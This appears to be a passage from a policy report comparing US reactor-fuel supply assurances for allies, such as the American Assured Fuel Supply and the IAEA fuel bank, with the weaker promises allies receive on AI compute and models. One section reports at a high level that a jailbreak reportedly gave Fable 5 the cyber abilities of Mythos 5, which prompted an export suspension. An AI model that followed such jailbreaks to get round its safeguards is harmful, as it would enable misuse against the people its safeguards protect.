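Governments that distrusted the new proposals could point to this history, and Iran could also point to its own. Nixon had promised it American fuel in 1974, and the AEC had signed contracts for two reactors. By the spring of 1979, after the Iranian revolution, the Department of Energy listed both contracts among those that might end and described the projects as uncertain. Iran had also invested in Eurodif but received no enriched uranium from it after the revolution. Supporters of fuel assurances could fairly answer that the new Iranian government had abandoned much of the Shah's nuclear programme, but this would hardly persuade an Iranian official to depend on foreign suppliers again.

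The 1978 Act also shows that the Arms Control Association was right to warn that Congress might restrict the American reserve. A president who promises fuel in good faith may be unable to bind Congress. The best solution was to let an international body hold the stock, which is the reasoning behind the IAEA bank.

Other objections concerned rights. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Critics read this as covering enrichment, although the text does not mention it, and they saw a promise of fuel as an attempt to get states to give up that right in exchange. Supporters replied that no state had to accept the offer. This reply was more convincing once the United States, like Russia and the IAEA, no longer asked customers to give up enrichment.

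Many developing countries still suspected that a voluntary scheme would become mandatory. Bush had given them some reason to by pairing his offer of fuel with a call for tighter limits on selling enrichment technology. In 2005 the Group of Eight, a club of large economies that included most of the main suppliers, extended a freeze on new exports of this technology by a year. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to stricter conditions for such sales, but not the full ban Bush had wanted.

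The complaint about inequality was the hardest to answer. ElBaradei had proposed a five-year moratorium on new enrichment and reprocessing plants in all countries, rich and poor. Governments ignored it, so supporters of a fuel bank could not claim that everyone was giving something up. They could still argue that the bank did no harm to countries without centrifuges.

The eight governments that voted against the Angarsk reserve in 2009 included Argentina, Brazil, Pakistan and South Africa, which had all enriched uranium at some point. Egypt and Malaysia also voted against it, though neither had enriched uranium. For these two, the principle probably mattered more than any plant they expected to build.

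### Whether assurances kept any country from enriching

There seems to be no documented case of a government dropping an enrichment plan because of a fuel reserve. The best candidate is the United Arab Emirates, which promised in its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States not to enrich or reprocess. It also helped pay for the IAEA bank, so it evidently thought the idea useful. But it made its promise before the IAEA's Board had approved the bank and two years before the AAFS opened. It also wanted American cooperation and had no enrichment programme to abandon. It then bought fuel under long-term contracts with several companies. Its case is good evidence that a country can forgo enrichment when the market offers enough suppliers, but weaker evidence that a reserve persuades a country to do so.

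Iran is a clearer example of fuel supply failing to change a country's decision. It continued enriching uranium after Russia began delivering fuel for its Bushehr reactor in December 2007. Iran may have doubted that Russia would keep supplying it, but in that case a promise of American fuel would have had even less effect, because Iran's government trusted the United States least of all.

Brazil's case is more ambiguous. It was among the countries waiting for American enrichment contracts in the summer of 1974, and a year later it agreed to buy a complete fuel cycle, including an enrichment plant, from West Germany. This sequence suggests that the closed American order book pushed Brazil towards its own plant. However, GAO reported that American limits on selling enrichment technology and on reprocessing were part of the reason American companies failed to win reactor orders in Brazil and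 Iran between 1975 and 1977, so Brazil apparently also wanted the technology for its own sake. *Memorandum From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* reported that the German deal was still largely intact, although the enrichment plant would reportedly be smaller.

Enrichment spread more slowly than American officials had feared. GAO's *Implementation and Impact of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Act of 1978* (1981) noted that demand for enrichment and reprocessing technology had been lower than expected. By then the United States had tightened its conditions and upset many of its customers, so faith in American promises is an unlikely explanation. The slump in reactor orders and the new European suppliers explain the slow spread better. GAO's *Evaluation of Selected Features of U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Law and Policy* (1980) had already called it outdated to rely on American enrichment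 as a tool against proliferation, because other countries could now sell the same service. This competition also made each customer less vulnerable to being cut off.

The AAFS is hard to judge because nobody has drawn on it. That could be because it reassured governments so well that they stopped worrying, because the ordinary market always delivered, or because hardly any country wanted the product. The lack of use gives almost no reason to prefer one explanation over another.

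Other evidence favours the last two. The Department of Energy itself says that supply has never been completely disrupted. Several countries that started building their first reactors after 2011, including Belarus, Turkey, Bangladesh and Egypt, bought them from Russia together with a supply of fuel. They had little need for a reserve they could draw on only through an American company.

Showing that a reserve had changed a decision would require internal government documents, such as a cabinet paper that weighed a national plant against the reserve, or an enrichment budget that officials cut after confirming that their country qualified. Such papers usually stay secret for decades. A supplier could collect weaker evidence sooner by letting governments ask in advance whether they would be eligible. A country that asked would at least be treating the reserve as part of its plans.

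## Competing claims from American users

American power plants can draw on the reserve too, so even a foreign government that knew it qualified would not know how much uranium would be left when it asked. Bodman set the uranium aside in 2005 only for foreign customers. Since then, Congress has given American utilities a claim to the reserve, merged it with a programme meant to help American uranium mines, and banned the Russian fuel that some of those utilities relied on.

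### How American utilities gained access

When the National Nuclear Security Administration awarded the downblending contract in June 2007, it still described the reserve as a supply for countries "not pursuing their own enrichment and reprocessing technologies". About six months later, Congress contributed money to the IAEA bank in the 2008 budget and, in an attached explanatory statement, recommended opening the American reserve to domestic buyers. The Department of Energy followed that recommendation in its 2011 notice.

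The department could probably have refused, because such statements guide agencies but do not have the force of a statute. But an agency rarely ignores the committees that fund it, and sharing the uranium must have looked harmless if an international bank was about to serve the foreign customers. The bank that justified the sharing did not receive all its uranium until December 2019. By then, foreign customers had shared the AAFS with American utilities for more than eight years.

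American utilities can also apply for the uranium more easily than foreign buyers. They can apply directly, without nonproliferation credentials, an export licence or the State Department's agreement. On the 2013 application form, the Department of Energy asks about a supply disruption only for "the foreign recipient", although the 2011 notice requires every applicant to prove one. This is probably a drafting error by officials who still had foreign customers in mind, but an American utility could complete the form without saying that it had lost any fuel.

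### A reserve for American mines

By early 2020 only three American uranium mines were operating, down from more than 250 in 1980, and the country's one conversion plant had been idle since 2017. GAO's *Uranium Management* (2020) describes how two mining companies asked the Commerce Department to investigate whether uranium imports threatened national security. After the investigation, the president set up the Nuclear Fuel Working Group, a committee of senior officials, to find ways to revive domestic fuel production.

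In February 2020 the Department of Energy asked Congress for $150 million to start a separate uranium reserve, and the working group's strategy explained the idea further that April. The reserve would provide uranium in a market disruption, and the department also expected it to support at least two American mines and help bring back conversion. Officials thought it would need about $150 million a year for ten years. GAO could not find out how officials had arrived at that figure, and the department had not yet decided what form of uranium to buy or what rules would govern the reserve. Congress gave the NNSA $75 million for the reserve that December.

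Miners benefit from this reserve when the government buys their uranium, but a later sale could hurt them by lowering prices. The AAFS, by contrast, is useful to its customers only if the government is willing to sell.

The $75 million would not have bought much reactor fuel. At the April 2020 market price of $33.25 a pound, it would have bought about 2.3 million pounds of uranium oxide, enough to make about 85 tonnes of LEU at the AAFS grade, or a little over two reloads. The department would probably have had to pay American miners more than the market price, and so would have got less. Converting and enriching the uranium for reactor use would have cost extra.

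### What the 2023 Act requires

The Nuclear Fuel Security Act became law on 22 December 2023. The Act, now in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, directs the Energy Secretary to merge the Uranium Reserve Program into the AAFS and to "refill and expand" the combined stock. It sets no quantity, deadline or budget for doing so.

Congress was much more specific about high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which is enriched to between 5% and 20% and which many planned reactor designs need. In the same Act, it asked the Secretary to seek to provide three tonnes of HALEU by September 2024, eight more by the end of 2025 and ten more by June 2026. That work has slipped, and GAO reports that in April 2026 the department expected to have about 21 tonnes by the end of 2028. Officials can put off refilling the AAFS more easily because the Act sets no deadline for it.

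The Act also requires the new uranium to be mined, converted and enriched in the United States or, if that is not practicable, in an allied or partner country. A complete refill would take 2,300 tonnes of natural uranium, which American mines would need about 35 years to produce at the depressed rate of 2019, or just over four years at the 2018 rate. The Secretary would therefore probably have to use the exception for allies. The Secretary can waive the Act's broader rule on domestic sourcing, but that waiver does not cover this requirement.

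The U.S. Code requires the Secretary to maintain "a limited reserve" in case "a domestic or foreign recipient" loses its supply and cannot replace it through the market, but it gives neither priority. The Act's stated objectives could support either. One is to have enough domestically produced uranium to deal with a "reasonably anticipated supply disruption", in a quantity the Secretary sets after consulting American nuclear companies. Another is to keep a backup supply that supports the department's nonproliferation and civil nuclear goals. The Secretary must also consult American companies when expanding the AAFS, but has no duty to consult foreign customers.

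The phrase "limited reserve" may matter more than the missing ranking. A separate clause lets the Secretary make AAFS uranium available on any "reasonable and appropriate" terms and does not mention a disruption. Together, the two clauses seem to let the Secretary keep some uranium for emergencies and sell the rest in ordinary times. The 2011 notice restricts all sales to disruptions, but the department wrote that notice and could replace it. A foreign government that hears the AAFS has grown should therefore ask how much of it is reserved for emergencies.

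Two provisions of the Act should make a release easier. One exempts the AAFS from the requirement to find that a sale would not harm American uranium companies, which had been one possible obstacle. The other directs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to speed up decisions related to the programme, apparently including export licences, as far as existing law permits.

### What the government has paid for since

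In March 2024 Congress made up to $2.72 billion available to carry out the Act, on condition that the government first banned or limited imports of Russian enriched uranium. In January 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) awarded three companies $900 million each, $2.7 billion in total. Orano's award was to build LEU capacity, and the awards to a Centrus subsidiary and a newer company, General Matter, were for HALEU. If the awards came from the 2024 money, almost none of it is left for the AAFS.

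These awards pay for enrichment plants and give the government almost no uranium. The department had earlier planned to encourage new plants by buying their fuel and reselling it, which would have let it hold some LEU for a time. GAO reports that the department dropped this plan in August 2025, after negotiations suggested that paying for construction would produce more capacity. The Orano award alone exceeds the value of the whole AAFS, which was roughly $600 million by the NNSA's 2006 figures. New plants would do more than a refilled reserve to prevent a lasting shortage, but Orano does not expect to start enriching until the 2030s.

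There is no clear public evidence that the department has refilled or expanded the AAFS. GAO's August 2026 review and the January announcement both discuss the federal programmes for enriched uranium at length without mentioning it. The department may have merged the two programmes administratively, since that would cost little. The NNSA notice published in January 2024 does not show whether anything changed, because an official signed it two days before the Act became law.

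Congress has also directed that the proceeds of some uranium sales now go into an American Energy Independence Fund, which the department can spend on the same programmes once Congress approves. The wording seems to cover only uranium connected with the 2024 money. If so, the proceeds from the original 230 tonnes would still go to the Treasury.

### Demand created by the Russian import ban

In October 2020, the United States extended an agreement that let Russia supply about 17% of American enrichment demand over the following 20 years. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Congress replaced that policy with a ban, which took effect on 11 August 2024.

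The waivers available until the end of 2027 make American companies less likely to turn to the AAFS. The Department of Energy's *Instructions for Requesting a Waiver from the Secretary of Energy* (2024) put its Office of Nuclear Energy in charge of the process and gave companies an email address, whereas applications to the AAFS still had to be sent by post. An American company short of fuel in 2026 would have good reason to try for a waiver first.

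From January 2028 it will not have that choice unless Congress changes the law. Urenco has increased the capacity of its New Mexico plant by 15%, but Orano's plant will not be ready. In 2024 department officials hoped to support about 100 tonnes of new LEU production a year, compared with roughly 400 tonnes of lost Russian supply. They expected private companies to cover the rest. GAO criticised the department for not documenting any economic analysis of whether its support was large enough. The department now plans to finish such an analysis in June 2027, six months before the last waivers end.

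It is uncertain whether a utility that lost fuel because of the ban could buy from the AAFS. The 2011 notice does not exclude shortages caused by the American government. Officials could argue that utilities had more than three years to sign other contracts, so the market could have solved the problem. The utility could argue that Congress wanted enough uranium to cover a disruption that the government could reasonably anticipate, and that the government could anticipate this one because the law set a date for it.

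### Tritium and advanced reactors

Two other federal programmes need uranium that resembles the AAFS stock or could help refill it. There is no public sign that either has taken any from the reserve.

The NNSA supplies LEU to two Tennessee Valley Authority reactors that make tritium for nuclear weapons. This fuel cannot be subject to the peaceful-use promises the United States has made to foreign suppliers, so the NNSA cannot use LEU from Urenco's New Mexico plant, which relies on European technology. GAO finds that existing stocks will last until the early 2040s. After that the programme will need about 500,000 SWU a year.

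The AAFS might meet the requirement for unrestricted fuel. Its HEU came from American military stocks, which carry no such restrictions, but the uranium used to dilute it may have been foreign. If all of it is unrestricted, the reserve's 1.8 million SWU would supply the tritium programme for more than three years. The NNSA already plans to build up to three years of extra LEU during the 2030s, in case its new enrichment plants are late. If that plan failed, officials might well turn to the reserve in South Carolina, and a foreign utility would then compete with the weapons programme for the fuel.

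Advanced reactors have a more immediate need, but for HALEU rather than the LEU in the reserve. Fifteen companies asked the department for HALEU. It conditionally promised some to eight of them, but may not be able to deliver the full amounts. An enrichment plant could turn the AAFS into about 50 tonnes of HALEU. But the only American plant licensed to enrich that far for commercial customers, in Ohio, has been producing about 0.6 tonnes a year. At that rate, converting the reserve would take more than 80 years. New plants could eventually make the conversion practical.

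For now, the competition is over HEU that could refill the reserve. The department makes most of its HALEU by diluting HEU, and it could instead dilute the same material further, to the AAFS grade. The 21 tonnes of HALEU it expects to have by the end of 2028 would become about 95 tonnes at that grade, or two and a half reloads. The 2023 Act also requires the Secretary to consider making HALEU from stockpiles "intended for other purposes" if the department could replace the uranium in time. That wording is broad enough to include HEU that might otherwise refill the AAFS.

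### Two requests for 120 tonnes

Suppose that in early 2028 an American utility loses its Russian deliveries and asks for 120 tonnes. In the same week, a fuel fabricator asks for 120 tonnes for an allied country's utility whose supplier has stopped delivering. Each request would cover slightly more than three reloads. The AAFS holds 230 tonnes, 10 tonnes less than the two requests combined.

The published rules make both the American and the allied customer eligible if the market cannot replace their fuel. Neither can outbid the other, because the Department of Energy sets the price. Only the sale to the ally needs the State Department's agreement and an export licence.

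The rules do not establish who comes first, and the 2023 Act lets the department prioritise requests as it likes. The rules also do not specify whether the Secretary may sell the entire stock. The duty to maintain a limited reserve could mean keeping some uranium for the next emergency or just refilling the stock afterwards.

The American utility would probably come first even if nobody chose to favor it. Its application goes through fewer agencies, so officials could finish reviewing it while the State Department was still considering the allied one. If the Department of Energy sold uranium as each application became ready, the American utility would get 120 tonnes and the ally 110. The State Department has no power to delay the American sale until both applications are ready.

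The shortfall itself is easy to solve. If each utility accepted exactly three average reloads, the two would need 228 tonnes and the reserve could supply both. The department could also release one reload at a time. One for each utility would use 76 tonnes and leave 154, and the utilities would have until their next refuelling, perhaps 18 months later, to find another supplier. Applicants already state when the reactor needs the fuel and when the buyer wants to take ownership, so officials would know enough to plan the deliveries.

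The order of priority matters far more when many American utilities apply. The table shows how much the allied utility would receive if American requests totalled 120 tonnes or 400 tonnes (about one year of the lost Russian supply).

| How the department divides 230 tonnes | Ally's share if Americans ask for 120 tonnes | Ally's share if Americans ask for 400 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| American requests first | 110 tonnes | Nothing |
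| In proportion to the requests | 115 tonnes | 53 tonnes |
| Foreign requests first | 120 tonnes | 120 tonnes |

There are reasonable arguments for supplying either American reactors or the ally first. American taxpayers own the uranium, and an Energy Secretary who exported it while American reactors stood idle would struggle to defend the decision to Congress. But the American fleet needs about 2,000 tonnes a year, so another 120 would make little difference, while the same amount could keep the ally's only reactor running for more than four years. Nonproliferation also favours the ally if it might otherwise build an enrichment plant, since the United States already has one and is paying for more.

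An ally cannot know which argument would prevail, so in a general shortage it should plan on receiving nothing. The Secretary could give allies more assurance without a new law by reserving a fixed amount for foreign customers in advance, for example 114 tonnes, or three reloads. But a later Secretary could cancel the reservation, probably during the shortage it was meant for. Congress could make it firmer by writing the amount into the Act, but would have to do so before American utilities needed the uranium.

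## What allies are promised on AI compute and how access has been interrupted

The US government owns a publicly known reserve of about 230 tonnes of reactor fuel, but it seems to hold no equivalent stock of AI compute for allies. It promotes American chips and models abroad, licenses some of the sales and signs agreements about them with other governments. But the published terms of its main export programme and its chip rules set no capacity aside for a foreign customer whose supply fails. Some reserve could exist outside these programmes, but keeping it secret would defeat most of its purpose, because it could reassure only the governments that knew about it.

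Foreign users therefore rely on weaker promises. Permission to buy means that Washington will not block a sale, much as a nuclear cooperation agreement permits trade in fuel. Priority determines who is served first when supply is short. A contractual remedy lets the customer sue if the supplier breaks the contract. The counterpart of the uranium in South Carolina would be reserved capacity, meaning working chips, with a building and power, that someone is obliged to hand over.

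| | Permission to buy | Priority in a shortage | Contractual remedy | Reserved capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Exports Program | Faster licence review, no guarantee | No | No | No |
| AI diffusion rule of 2025 (withdrawn) | Yes, on security conditions | No | No | No |
| Chip rule of November 2026 | Without a licence for most close allies | No | No | No |
| Agreement with Qatar, 2026 | Yes | None announced | None announced | None announced |
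| Pentagon security-of-supply arrangements | No | Allies can ask for it on defence orders | No | No |
| Microsoft's pledge to European governments | No | No | Yes | Backup code, but no computing capacity |

### Government help for exporters

The broadest American offer is the American AI Exports Program, which carries out an executive order from President Trump. In March 2026 the Commerce Department announced a call for proposals from companies, and its under secretary for international trade spoke of exporting "our AI to allies around the world" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase*, 2026). Companies had to form consortia and offer a "full stack" of hardware, data pipelines, models, security and applications, but they did not have to name a buyer.

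The department received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November it chose 33 consortia, led by 19 companies that include Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, because the administration now calls AI "super intelligence". Stan (2026) reported in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that American commercial diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers from a "menu". From 30 November, companies could also apply for help with a single deal without offering every layer.

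The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) offers benefits only to the seller. A chosen consortium may get introductions to foreign officials, referrals for federal financing and quicker review of its export licence applications. Quicker review does not give the customer priority for chips. The Commerce Department also stated that its choice of a package guarantees neither a licence nor financing. It asked applicants who would build, own and operate the package, but not what would happen to a buyer if the service stopped.

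One clause could give an ally more control by allowing a foreign company, in exceptional cases, to supply most of the hardware, or the models, in a package for its own country. A French developer, for example, could provide the models for France but not for Germany. A country that used this option would have at least one layer that Washington could not easily withdraw.

In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argued that the government should stop using the programme to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway and run it as economic statecraft instead. If they are right about the deals, the programme adds little to what allies could already buy.

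### Who comes first when chips are short

American chip rules protect only American buyers in a shortage. In January 2026 *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences to sell certain chips to China and Macau.

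The conditions in the text filed with the Federal Register protect customers in the United States. Sales to China must not divert capacity at foundries (factories that make chips for other companies) from chips of similar or greater sophistication for American users. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers receive for use in the United States. Because the conditions compare Chinese orders only with American ones, a Japanese or German buyer would have no grounds under them to complain if exports to China delayed its order.

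Allies have one older route to priority, the Defense Production Act, which lets the US government make companies fill certain defence orders before others. The Pentagon has arrangements with more than a dozen allies that let them ask for this treatment. Computing hardware for an allied military might qualify, but hardware for a foreign bank or hospital almost certainly would not.

### Permission to buy chips

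The terms on which allies can buy advanced chips have changed several times since January 2025. That month the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have required licences worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. Eighteen close allies and partners would have faced few limits. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, other countries and companies would have gained access to the most advanced American models and to large clusters of chips if they accepted certain security measures. Bush made a similar conditional offer of reactor fuel in 2004, but he asked countries to give up a technology.

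Exporters were due to comply with most of the diffusion rule from May 2025. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, amid protests from industry and allied governments, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). For the next 18 months companies could not be sure which parts still applied. An ally that had planned its data centres around a favourable tier would have lost that status before it could use it, but would also have escaped the accompanying licensing system.

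The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally removed most of the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026 and replaced it with a narrower one. It had announced the new rule only four days earlier, and companies could comment only once it was in force. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the new rule is meant to stop customers from getting round existing restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. Most close allies still face no location-based licence requirement when they buy AI chips.

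Some American partners now need a license. The rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a risk that buyers there will pass chips on to China. Thailand is a treaty ally of the United States, which named Brazil a major non-NATO ally in 2019. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for dealings among companies that the US government has approved in advance. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

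The licence requirement for the five countries does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. A Singaporean cloud company therefore needs a licence to put advanced chips in Singapore, while an American competitor there does not. The exemption makes sense if the worry is diversion, since American companies are easier to police. It also makes it harder for a government to build capacity under its own control than to rent it from an American company.

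Some conditions stay with the chips after delivery, much as American consent rights stay with uranium. Chips now need a licence if they are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS uses for chips. That equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, which rates about 15,800. The diffusion rule had let companies export more than twice that amount as a small order without a licence, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

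If an ally's data centre takes on enough Chinese customers, this rule requires its operator to get American authorisation for chips it already owns, even those bought years earlier, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Centres already above the limit had 90 days to get a licence. A centre that cannot show its suppliers who its customers are may also find it hard to buy more chips, because BIS will presume that the exporter knew of a violation.

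Israel has close relations with Washington but falls outside the country groups whose chip designers can get "authorized" status, which lets factories make and transfer a designer's advanced chips without a licence. Holland & Knight warn that Israeli designers will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually.

The rule may also change again. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was a service outside its controls, and it supported a bill to widen its authority. Congress has not passed that bill, so WilmerHale doubts whether BIS has the legal power to impose every part of the rule. A successful court challenge would probably help foreign data centres, but they would have to plan without knowing the result.

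### Agreements between governments

In November 2026 the U.S. Commerce Department agreed to let Qatar import tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced American chips, according to *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). The announcement is about permission to export, so Qatar still has to buy the chips, and Nvidia or another company must have them available to sell.

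A buyer planning a large data centre has to commit money to land and power before the chips arrive. A government-level agreement of this kind is useful because it makes a refused licence less likely, but it doesn't provide spare machines if a delivery fails.

Britain signed a less substantial agreement with the United States, the Technology Prosperity Deal, in September 2025. It covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing, but it is a memorandum of understanding that creates no legal rights. In December the Financial Times reported that Washington had suspended the deal because it was unhappy with Britain's progress on lowering trade barriers, including food standards and a tax on digital services. Britain lost no chips as a result, but the case shows how easily an unrelated trade dispute can disrupt a technology agreement, even one with a very close ally.

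### What cloud companies promise Europe

European governments have worried that an American president could order American companies to stop serving them. In response, Microsoft promised in April 2025 to use every legal means, including going to court, to contest any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. It said it would write this promise into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission. It also said it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and arrange for European partners to keep services running if it lost.

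This is the closest to insurance of all the promises to foreign users, because the customer has a written commitment and there is a plan in case the company loses in court. But the protection could come too late. An American company normally has to obey a lawful order while challenging it, unless a judge suspends the order, and a lawsuit can take far longer than a hospital or ministry can wait. The European partners would also need enough data centres, staff and chips to take over, which backup code does not provide.

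Amazon built its European Sovereign Cloud in Germany and runs it separately from its other regions. Amazon says the service can keep operating if it loses its connection to the rest of the world, and that staff living in the European Union have independent access to a copy of the source code. This offers protection against a cut cable or an order aimed at the American headquarters, but how well the service would run over several years without new American chips is less clear.

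Neither design guarantees access to the latest AI models, which usually belong to another company. When Anthropic had to withdraw two of its models in June 2026, it asked Amazon's cloud business to revoke access in every region, according to a Reuters report cited in The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic's Fable 5*. European customers could lose the model their software ran on even if they kept their data and servers.

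### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A Commerce Department order on 12 June led to that withdrawal. The order required Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was on general sale with extra safeguards, and Mythos 5 went to fewer customers with some of those safeguards lifted.

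Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. The order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, without trying to sort users by nationality. Its other models stayed available. Dean Ball, a former White House official, thought users might have to prove their citizenship to regain access.

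The order, as Anthropic described it, made no exception for allies. British customers lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else, even though Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, had helped test the model's safeguards in the weeks before its launch.

The government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced*, reported for CNN that Amazon had found a method said to give Fable 5 the abilities of Mythos, which is unusually good at exploiting software weaknesses. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also said the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern. Without those details, outsiders cannot easily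 tell whether the government overreacted or Anthropic underestimated the problem.

Anthropic's other disputes with the government made the June order harder for foreign customers to interpret. The company had reportedly refused to let the government use its technology for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and it was suing the Pentagon for labelling it a "supply chain risk". The order may have had nothing to do with these disputes, but foreign customers had no way to check.

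The interruption lasted about two and a half weeks. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). It is unclear whether any were foreign. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that the decision followed a review of national security concerns.

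Customers could hardly have prepared for the suspension. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. The article also warns that companies might be using the models without realising it, because internal tools and customer software can send requests to them automatically. Those tools could stop working even at companies where nobody used Claude directly.

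In November BIS removed a separate control on the export of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, along with the rest of the diffusion rule. This is only partly reassuring, because the government cited general national security authorities in June and could presumably try to do so again. A stock of spare chips would not have helped foreign users, who still had plenty of hardware but had lost the right to use the software.

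### Staged releases and capacity shortages

A company can also limit access before customers come to depend on a model. In June the White House asked OpenAI to restrict its forthcoming GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default". Gold attributes the request to the model's advanced capabilities.

OpenAI released its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in stages that September. It said a limited group of organisations would get the model first, and paying ChatGPT users and software developers would follow over the coming days. It restricted the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers because it judged those abilities dangerous enough to reach the "Critical" level of its own safety framework. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

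Delays like these are less disruptive than the June suspension because nobody loses a service they already use. They still matter to an allied government that wants to use the strongest model to find weaknesses in its own networks. That government depends on OpenAI, and perhaps on the White House, to put it on the list.

Ordinary capacity shortages have also restricted access, though less dramatically. In March 2025 OpenAI temporarily limited how many images ChatGPT users could make, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that demand was "melting" the company's chips. The limits had nothing to do with nationality or foreign policy. Extra compute would have fixed the problem, but few people would want a government to use an emergency reserve for image generation.

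### Sanctions and company decisions

An American company may also cut off a foreign customer on its own initiative, even one that is part of an allied government. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft, whose terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, investigated and found evidence that supported parts of the report. In September it disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The US government had not ordered the cut-off, so a promise from it would not have protected against this.

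Sanctions can have wider effects than the government imposing them intends. In July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft then cut off Nayara's email and other services, although neither American nor Indian law seems to have required it. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, arguing that it had paid for the services and that Microsoft was acting on its own reading of European rules. Microsoft restored the services within days, so in this case a customer with a contract and access to a local court got a quick remedy.

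The best-known dispute concerns the International Criminal Court. President Trump imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Many Europeans took this as proof that the US government could cut off an international institution's access to American technology.

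Microsoft denied this. It said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's "disconnection" and had never stopped or suspended its services to the court itself. The two accounts conflict less than the argument suggests, because Khan lost his account while the court kept its service. It remains unclear whether Microsoft, the court under pressure from the sanctions, or both together made the decision about Khan.

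In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with OpenDesk, a German open-source alternative. Badenwerk made a similar choice in 1979, when it gave up American enrichment because it feared future licensing decisions. The court could replace its office software fairly easily, but it would have had far fewer alternative suppliers of advanced AI chips.

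## Designing and testing a supplier-held reserve of AI compute

A backup supply matters most to customers with few alternative sellers, and buyers of AI compute have fewer than reactor operators do. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies.

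No government seems to have published a plan for a compute reserve like the AAFS, so the design and tests below are hypothetical. They draw on experience with the fuel reserves, and their thresholds, discounts and deadlines are illustrative assumptions.

### Published proposals and their critics

The closest published idea is a reserve held by customers instead of the supplier. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) suggests that countries such as Japan, South Korea and European states jointly buy and maintain "strategic inventories of advanced accelerators", the chips that do most AI computing. They would also keep open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can run, in case they lost access to American ones. The aim is to stop any single supplier or government from halting the group's most important uses of AI. Brookings concedes that this would not close the gap with the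 United States.

Belfield instead proposes an allied AI project led by the United States, and compares it in a footnote to the international "nuclear bank" that President Eisenhower proposed in 1953. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes an agency modelled on the IAEA, with shared pools of compute. Countries that seriously or repeatedly broke the agency's rules could lose access. Such a pool would be as much a reward for good conduct as a backup, so it might not do much to reassure a country that feared political exclusion.

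*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) uses the phrase "compute reserve" for a different idea, a scheme to control the pace of AI development. One or more governments would buy most or all of the leading chips at market prices, then release them faster or slower depending on how well society was coping. The paper lists serious drawbacks, including the large initial cost, higher chip prices and the power the scheme would give to the officials in charge. A backup for allies would need far fewer chips and give officials much less power, but it would still have the first two problems on a smaller scale.

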